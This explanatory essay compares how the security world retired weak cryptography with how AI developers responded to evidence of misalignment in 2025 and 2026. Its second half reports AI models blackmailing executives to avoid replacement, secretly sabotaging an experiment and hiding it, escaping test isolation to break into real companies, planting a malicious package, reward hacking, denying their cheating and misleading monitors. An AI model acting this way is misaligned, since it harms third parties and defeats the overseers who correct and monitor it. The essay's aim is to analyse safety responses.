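In early December 2026, US agencies and AI companies warned of weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish an attack or name the affected algorithms. The warning appears to concern public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on encryption keys and to sign data. It does not concern MD5 or SHA-1. It tests whether industry will act without a public working attack, but after only a few days it is too early to tell.

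The agencies wanted organisations to make a planned change sooner. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which should resist such a machine. They include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

### Four days of statements

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes their assessment that the advances "do not present an immediate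 and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice.

Late on 3 December, NIST followed with a few paragraphs telling organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with critical systems, and saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) pointed out that NIST had named no algorithms. He also thought its statement of confidence referred to a separate paper, published by Anthropic on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That paper's result had no practical use for an attacker.

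On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program will not fix them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice paper. The companies still did not name the algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the government and the companies took to warn the public.

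### Which algorithms?

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to identify the affected algorithms on the day of the first warning. The NSA's technical advisory told operators to list the public-key algorithms in their systems and to look especially for those missing from its two most recent lists of approved algorithms. Its examples included a signature method called EdDSA and every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. These examples cover P-256 and the Curve25519 family, the 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet's traffic, but not RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies had not mentioned any progress in building quantum ones.

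A partial attack could well endanger small curves but not large ones. The best published attack on an n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) operations, which is 2^128 for P-256 and 2^192 for P-384. If a hypothetical new method halved both exponents, breaking P-256 would take 2^64 operations, which a large organisation could attempt, but breaking P-384 would take 2^96, which nobody could.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, doubted the inference. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he noted that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. A list of unapproved algorithms would therefore include P-256 whether or not anybody had a new attack on it. He suspected a simpler reason for the urgency: AI is getting better at mathematics, and the government knows how slowly it changes its own systems. The White House had told federal agencies to deploy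 DNSSEC by December 2009, and almost 17 years later NIST can still find federal domains without it.

Hurst is right that the list proves little, but a footnote in the advisory somewhat supports the other reading. The NSA accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys for some old systems, although these keys are also below its minimum and cryptographers usually rate them slightly weaker than P-256. The passages Valsorda quotes contain no such exception for P-256. However, many old devices can check only RSA signatures, which would explain the footnote without any attack.

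The companies' statement three days later settled part of the disagreement by confirming that the NSA's warning referred to real discoveries and was more than a general reminder to hurry. It left open which algorithms those discoveries affect.

Other experts mostly agreed with Valsorda about the curves. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin thought AI systems had found an attack just good enough to threaten some curves. Because the NSA still accepts RSA, he guessed the AI systems had made no progress on factoring large numbers. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier also read the advisory as implying a break in elliptic curves. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

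Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, according to Soghoian. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The 256-bit curves are the best guess so far, but the public evidence is a list, a footnote and an unnamed source.

### Who changed their plans?

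Anthropic and OpenAI made the clearest change. They had expected to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

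NIST promised to bring its dates forward but had not yet said to when. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out those dates only five weeks earlier, on 27 October. The report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), and disallows them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

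The UK's National Cyber Security Centre kept its 2025 timetable, under which organisations should finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the warning was a reason for those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others. It is unclear whether his agency has seen the findings. Its calm is reassuring if it has. Otherwise, its response suggests that an unexplained warning has little effect on an organisation that already has a plan.

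The two AI companies are a poor test of whether industry needs to see a working attack before it acts, because they found the weaknesses themselves and know how serious they are. Cloudflare also had more information than the public. The many banks, hospitals and equipment makers that know only what the agencies have published will be a better test, but it is too early to see what they will do.

The timing also makes the warning's effect hard to measure. Google had already chosen 2029 for its own transition, and an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the main federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Companies already making a faster transition could therefore endorse one without changing much. Deadlines can also slip, as NIST's own deadline for SHA-1 signatures did by three years.

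Bellovin recalled an earlier campaign that may make some organisations cautious. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised those who had not yet moved not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for post-quantum algorithms instead. If Valsorda is right, some of the organisations that ignored the 2005 advice have the safer algorithm, at least for now.

### HAWK, withdrawn within a day

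In July 2026 a published attack had ended another signature scheme, HAWK, almost at once. HAWK was a post-quantum proposal that nobody had deployed. In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) had listed it among the schemes still under consideration.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and HAWK's has hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation, which an attacker has to recover. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would reduce the attacker's task to a problem in about half as many dimensions, but they had not shown how to find such a symmetry.

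Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness. The model worked mostly on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in lattices and mainly helped manage the project.

| Version of HAWK | Earlier estimated cost of recovering a key | Cost after the attack |
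|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target for cryptanalysts | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic's researchers recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. The two versions the designers had proposed for real use remained far too hard to attack in practice. Breaking even the smaller one would take about 270 million times as much work as a birthday search on SHA-1.

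Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, which gave them weeks to check the mathematics in private before it was published on 28 July. They withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after publication, according to a summary of NIST's mailing list by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) confirms the withdrawal and quotes one of the designers, Leo Ducas, who said that HAWK was not completely broken but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. NIST has since marked HAWK as withdrawn, according to Encryption Consulting.

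HAWK's designers gave it up over an attack that nobody could carry out against the proposed versions, whereas CAs kept issuing SHA-1 certificates for almost 11 years after the first theoretical attack. The most obvious difference is that HAWK had no users, so its designers could abandon it with one message without breaking any website or payment terminal. Their quick decision is a good sign for how cryptographers treat theoretical attacks, but it is weak evidence of how fast anyone could replace elliptic curves after a similar announcement.

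### Secrecy or publication

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for hash functions. The team that forged a CA certificate in 2008 withheld its method for ten weeks, and the main CA involved needed only hours to stop signing with MD5. Elliptic curves are in far more systems, and software support for post-quantum signatures is still limited. Browsers can reject forged certificates once they stop accepting the old algorithm, but switching algorithms doesn't protect encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Publishing a practical attack would let anyone with such recordings and enough computing power start reading them.

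Soghoian objected that secrecy left the public to rely on hints. He understood that the people who knew the details had promised not to reveal them, and academic cryptographers had said very little. He feared a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. He also raised the possibility that the NSA had known of the weaknesses for years and kept them secret to exploit them, though only people with access to classified information could say whether it had.

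The secrecy caused confusion within hours. Otto linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice paper, which concerned the standards the NSA wanted people to adopt. Schneier was surprised at first that the NSA recommended newer, less studied algorithms as a defence against AI. A cautious administrator could reasonably have decided to wait. The two AI companies did not rule out this interpretation until 5 December.

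It also leaves open what to use for certificates that cannot yet use ML-DSA. The NSA accepts RSA and P-384 as stopgaps, while Prince advises treating both RSA and elliptic curves as affected. Hurst argued that people did not need to know which curves were weak to know what to do next. He is right about where they should end up, but someone who has to choose a stopgap this month does need to know, because a root certificate may stay in use for many years.

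Outsiders also cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The 2015 estimate of what a SHA-1 collision would cost let people compare that price with an attacker's budget. The December warning includes no price, so a manager who wants to postpone the work can take "no immediate threat" as permission.

Secrecy may not gain much time either, because other laboratories with capable models may find the same weaknesses on their own. Two companies found the December weaknesses separately. Similarly, another researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had drafted a different, weaker attack on HAWK 11 days before Anthropic published its own.

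The agencies could name the affected algorithms and still withhold the method, as the 2008 team did with MD5. Users would then know which stopgap to choose, and the warning would be harder to ignore. But naming the algorithms would also show other laboratories exactly where to look, and a capable AI model might then need only days to work out the method.

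## What the record suggests about evidence of AI misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Until a few years ago, concern about misalignment rested mostly on argument, much as concern about SHA-1 did before anyone had produced a collision. Researchers have since deliberately produced misaligned behaviour in the laboratory, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' computers during tests. AI developers responded to some of this evidence within weeks, whereas certificate authorities (CAs) took years to respond to MD5 collisions. But the developers fixed the parts of the problem that had known solutions much faster than the rest.

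### Why build a misaligned model?

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that there was hardly any strong evidence for the failures that worried them most. One was a model that performs well in training so that its developers will release it, and then pursues a different goal. Another was a model that behaves well under close monitoring but reward hacks elsewhere, meaning that it cheats on a task to earn the reward for completing it.

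They proposed creating such failures deliberately, in models too weak to do serious harm. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared this to studying a disease in mice. If researchers have made a model deceptive themselves, they can check whether a training method removes the deception or a detection method finds it. They cannot run that check on a model that is successfully deceiving them.

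Hubinger and colleagues also had a political reason for trying to produce misaligned models. They expected that they might one day have to ask developers to pause or to give up a profitable training method, and that complying would cost developers more as AI became more valuable. They wanted evidence that almost no serious researcher would dispute. Their precedent was the scientific consensus on ozone-damaging chemicals, which made it easier for governments to agree on the Montreal Protocol. If misaligned models proved very hard to produce, that would be useful too, because it would suggest the problem was smaller than they feared.

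The comparison with hash functions is an inference from the two histories and plays no part in their argument. It fits fairly well with the four degrees of realism they describe:

| What the demonstration establishes | Nearest event in the history of hash functions |
|---|---|
| A model can misbehave if researchers train or prompt it to | The 1993 pseudo-collision, from starting states the attackers picked |
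| It misbehaves in conditions that make this more likely | The colliding certificates of 2006, from a CA the researchers ran themselves |
| It misbehaves after ordinary training | The forged CA certificate of 2008, from a commercial CA |
| It misbehaves although its developers trained it not to | Flame's certificate, forged after Microsoft had barred CAs from signing with MD5 |

The last row is the loosest match, because Flame's makers used a service that Microsoft had overlooked, while Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a model that learns to misbehave only when it will not be caught.

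Every AI demonstration is also weaker evidence than a hash collision. A collision found in a laboratory breaks the same function that CAs use, but misbehaviour that researchers induce may have different causes from misbehaviour that arises on its own, so a fix for one may not work on the other. Hubinger and colleagues called this a real risk and recommended inducing each failure in several different ways.

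### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 leading models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to VentureBeat, each model worked in a simulated company, where it could read the company's email and act without approval. The researchers then threatened the model's existence or goals, for example with a plan to replace it. Some models blackmailed an executive, at rates of up to 96%, and others leaked confidential documents. When the researchers removed the threats, the models almost always behaved harmlessly.

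Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025), which puts the study in the second row of the table. A sceptic could reasonably say that the researchers had built a situation in which blackmail was the obvious move. Stevens and colleagues had admitted a similar limitation in 2007, that they had fooled only their own CA.

Anthropic changed its training anyway. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces the behaviour to a gap. Nearly all the company's alignment training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. Its researchers tried several ways of filling the gap:

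- Training on scenarios very similar to the test, with responses in which the model behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- Rewriting those responses so that the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%.
- Training the model to advise a user who faces an ethical dilemma gave the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on a broader set of tests.
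- In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, four months after the study. By comparison, certificate authorities took four years and five months from the first MD5 collision to stop signing with MD5.

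The comparison overstates Anthropic's achievement, because a perfect score on one test is narrower than retiring a hash function. After training on scenarios like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Random serial numbers at RapidSSL would have been a similarly narrow fix.

A year later, some of the same researchers looked for new failures in models from six developers (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, an AI agent works for a fictional laboratory and has already objected to the laboratory's next experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to succeed but changed nothing.

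Of the other eleven models, only Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and only once. But many of them blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, which came after Anthropic had solved the blackmail test, did this in 13 of 20 runs.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Reward hacking is an old fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent from about a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. In July 2026 the same fault led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

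The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have had no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They found flaws in an internal service for installing software, used it to leave each other messages, and reached the internet through it. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

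OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity crashed the installation service, and the engineers who rebuilt it wiped the message board without understanding what it was. The agents had made a new one by 8 July. OpenAI detected the break-in on 19 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

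OpenAI then acted quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the pause covered some aspects of training. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, was still on hold in late August.

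OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also entered real companies' systems. An outside partner had built the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

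In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

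Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, lists the company's changes. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training tasks, and built a program that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. It also asked its partners to confirm that each test is sealed off and that each task has a solution. Some of its work on reward hacking came earlier. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

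| Evidence | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail study, June 2025 | First Claude model with a perfect score, October 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude breaks into a real system, January 2026 | Anthropic finds the incident, August 2026 | 7 months |
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access, late May 2026 | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs, 19 July | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI detects the break-in, 19 July 2026 | New monitoring covers all tool use by its Astra models, 7 August | 19 days |
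| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | Anthropic reports three incidents, 30 July | 9 days |

Each of these intervals measures one company's reaction, so it is fairer to compare them with VeriSign's four-hour switch at RapidSSL than with the years the whole industry took to drop MD5. In the break-ins, the two longest delays came before anyone in charge understood what had happened. Once OpenAI and Anthropic knew, they responded faster than all but a few CAs or browser makers ever did.

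### From 0.8% to 62.8%

To compare the whole industry with the CAs, we would need to know whether every developer has fixed the same fault. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

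| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The seven models that cheated least all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose break-ins came to light that summer.

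Developers have not fixed reward hacking evenly. The worst model on the list cheats about 78 times as often as the best, and Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The tracker gives only one set of results, with no earlier ones for comparison, so it cannot confirm whether the incidents prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to solve the problem. Both companies were already working on reward hacking before the summer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so it is unlikely that anyone trained a model on them.

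A low rate may also be less reassuring than it looks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid's tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the percentages are not comparable. But Vaid's results, like OpenAI's message board, suggest that a score for agents working alone is a poor guide to how agents behave in a team.

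### Where AI developers have an advantage

Most MD5 certificates came from one company, VeriSign, and the leading AI models similarly come from a handful of developers. Most of these developers run their models on computers they control, so they can replace a model for all their customers at once, without waiting for old routers to be replaced. But anyone can download the weights of some models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody can recall those copies. According to InternetUA, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests.

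AI developers replace models at least as often as Google renewed its certificates, so a working fix can reach customers soon. Gray Swan, for example, lists three new Gemini 4 models from between 10 and 18 November. But each new model can also bring back an old fault, whereas a website that has moved to SHA-256 stays fixed. Anthropic found that its models had generally become less prone to twisting evidence in favour of continuing a task, yet Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this behaviour.

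Anthropic could search almost half a billion records of its own models' work, whereas nobody could search the internet for forged certificates that only a few victims had seen. Such records matter because AI developers overlook things as easily as Microsoft overlooked its licensing service. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident happened. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its systems, and wrote that this work missed "third-party evaluations above all".

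A website that replaced its MD5 certificate mostly protected other people, whereas an AI agent that cheats lets down the customer paying for it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fix ordinary cheating. That reason is weaker for rare, serious incidents. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in those tests, but the agents' behaviour still harmed it.

### Where AI developers are worse off

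SHA-256 had already existed for three years when Wang's team broke MD5, so MD5 users had a replacement. AI developers have nothing comparable to switch to, and Anthropic calls fully aligning very capable models "still an unsolved problem".

Isolating a test from the internet is a familiar engineering job, and in 2026 both companies tightened their isolation within weeks. Changing the models' behaviour took longer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic simulated the situation behind one of its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%.

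Simple instructions do not solve the problem either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of hacking tasks. The strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, the instructions sometimes increased cheating.

The substitutes for a real solution also cost money for as long as a company uses them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%. An AI developer under pressure therefore has more reason to cut back later than a CA did, because a CA that had changed its hash function had no such ongoing cost.

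Evidence of AI misalignment is easier to dispute than a hash collision. Anyone can check a collision in seconds by hashing both files, and Wang's team corrected its faulty first collisions overnight. By contrast, Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its assessment of its own incidents.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the internet it had reached was simulated. By September Anthropic had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It also engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate further for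 at least eight weeks.

The 30% for the newer models is equally debatable, because they took harmful actions only after writing, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. Lynch and colleagues had the same difficulty with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are far too small to establish whether the model would do the same in a real laboratory.

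Researchers do not agree on how to count cheating by AI models. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successes on hacking tasks, and reported that earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of all records or 3.4% of successful ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on such tasks in July and caught all five cheating. Most of the models denied it when asked.

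CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to hide or shape the written reasoning that researchers rely on. Anthropic has already seen a related problem. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Certificate authorities found one reason after another to wait, even though nobody could dispute the collisions. AI developers who want to wait can also dispute the evidence. They can say that the researchers pushed the model into the behavior, that the model was role-playing in an obvious test, or that the test was badly configured. Each of these objections has been at least partly true of some result.

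An AI developer that slows down risks losing its lead, just as a browser that refused certificates that relied on broken hashes before its rivals did risked losing users. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the same passage, in which he also put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

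Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the most expensive precaution of the year resembles Microsoft's decision in 2013 to set an end date for SHA-1, more than three years before anyone had produced a collision. But Microsoft had the history of MD5 in mind, and Amodei was speaking after the summer's incidents, so he probably meant that no new incident had prompted the delay.

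He thinks competition can also help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Gray Swan's public table could create similar pressure, as Chrome's warnings did when they made SHA-1 certificates embarrassing. This pressure works best on faults that outsiders can measure.

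Microsoft had already imposed a common deadline, which let the CAs overcome their version of the problem. No company can do the same for AI, because none controls a list that every computer checks before running a model. Amodei wants legislation to do this instead, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he argued that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

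On balance, these differences should make AI developers faster than CAs at fixing faults that are easy to measure and annoy customers. Developers should be no faster, and perhaps slower, at fixing faults that are rare, ambiguous and expensive to prevent. The uneven cheating rates only partly fit the first prediction, because ordinary cheating is among the easiest forms of misalignment to measure, yet some developers' models still cheat in half of all runs.

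### How little two hash functions can prove

MD5 and SHA-1 are barely independent cases. They share a basic design, the same few researchers broke them, and many of the same companies had to replace them. Browser makers also drew on their experience with MD5 when they planned the end of SHA-1. The same functions lasted for very different lengths of time in certificates, RADIUS and Git, which suggests that how long a fault persists depends more on the system around it than on the evidence against it. That is a reason to be careful about applying any number from this record to AI.

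The AI record is also short, covering only the 18 months since the blackmail study, and it depends heavily on what two companies chose to publish about themselves. In February 2006, 18 months after Wang's first collisions, an observer would have seen a lot of advice to abandon MD5 but could not have known that certificate authorities would keep signing with it for almost three more years.

The same delay can also carry more risk with AI than with hash functions. The industry had 12 years between the first theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first collision, but AI models gain new abilities in months. OpenAI took about eight weeks to stop the tests after the first sighting of forbidden internet access. That would have been remarkably fast for a certificate authority, but OpenAI's agents got inside Hugging Face in less than seven weeks.
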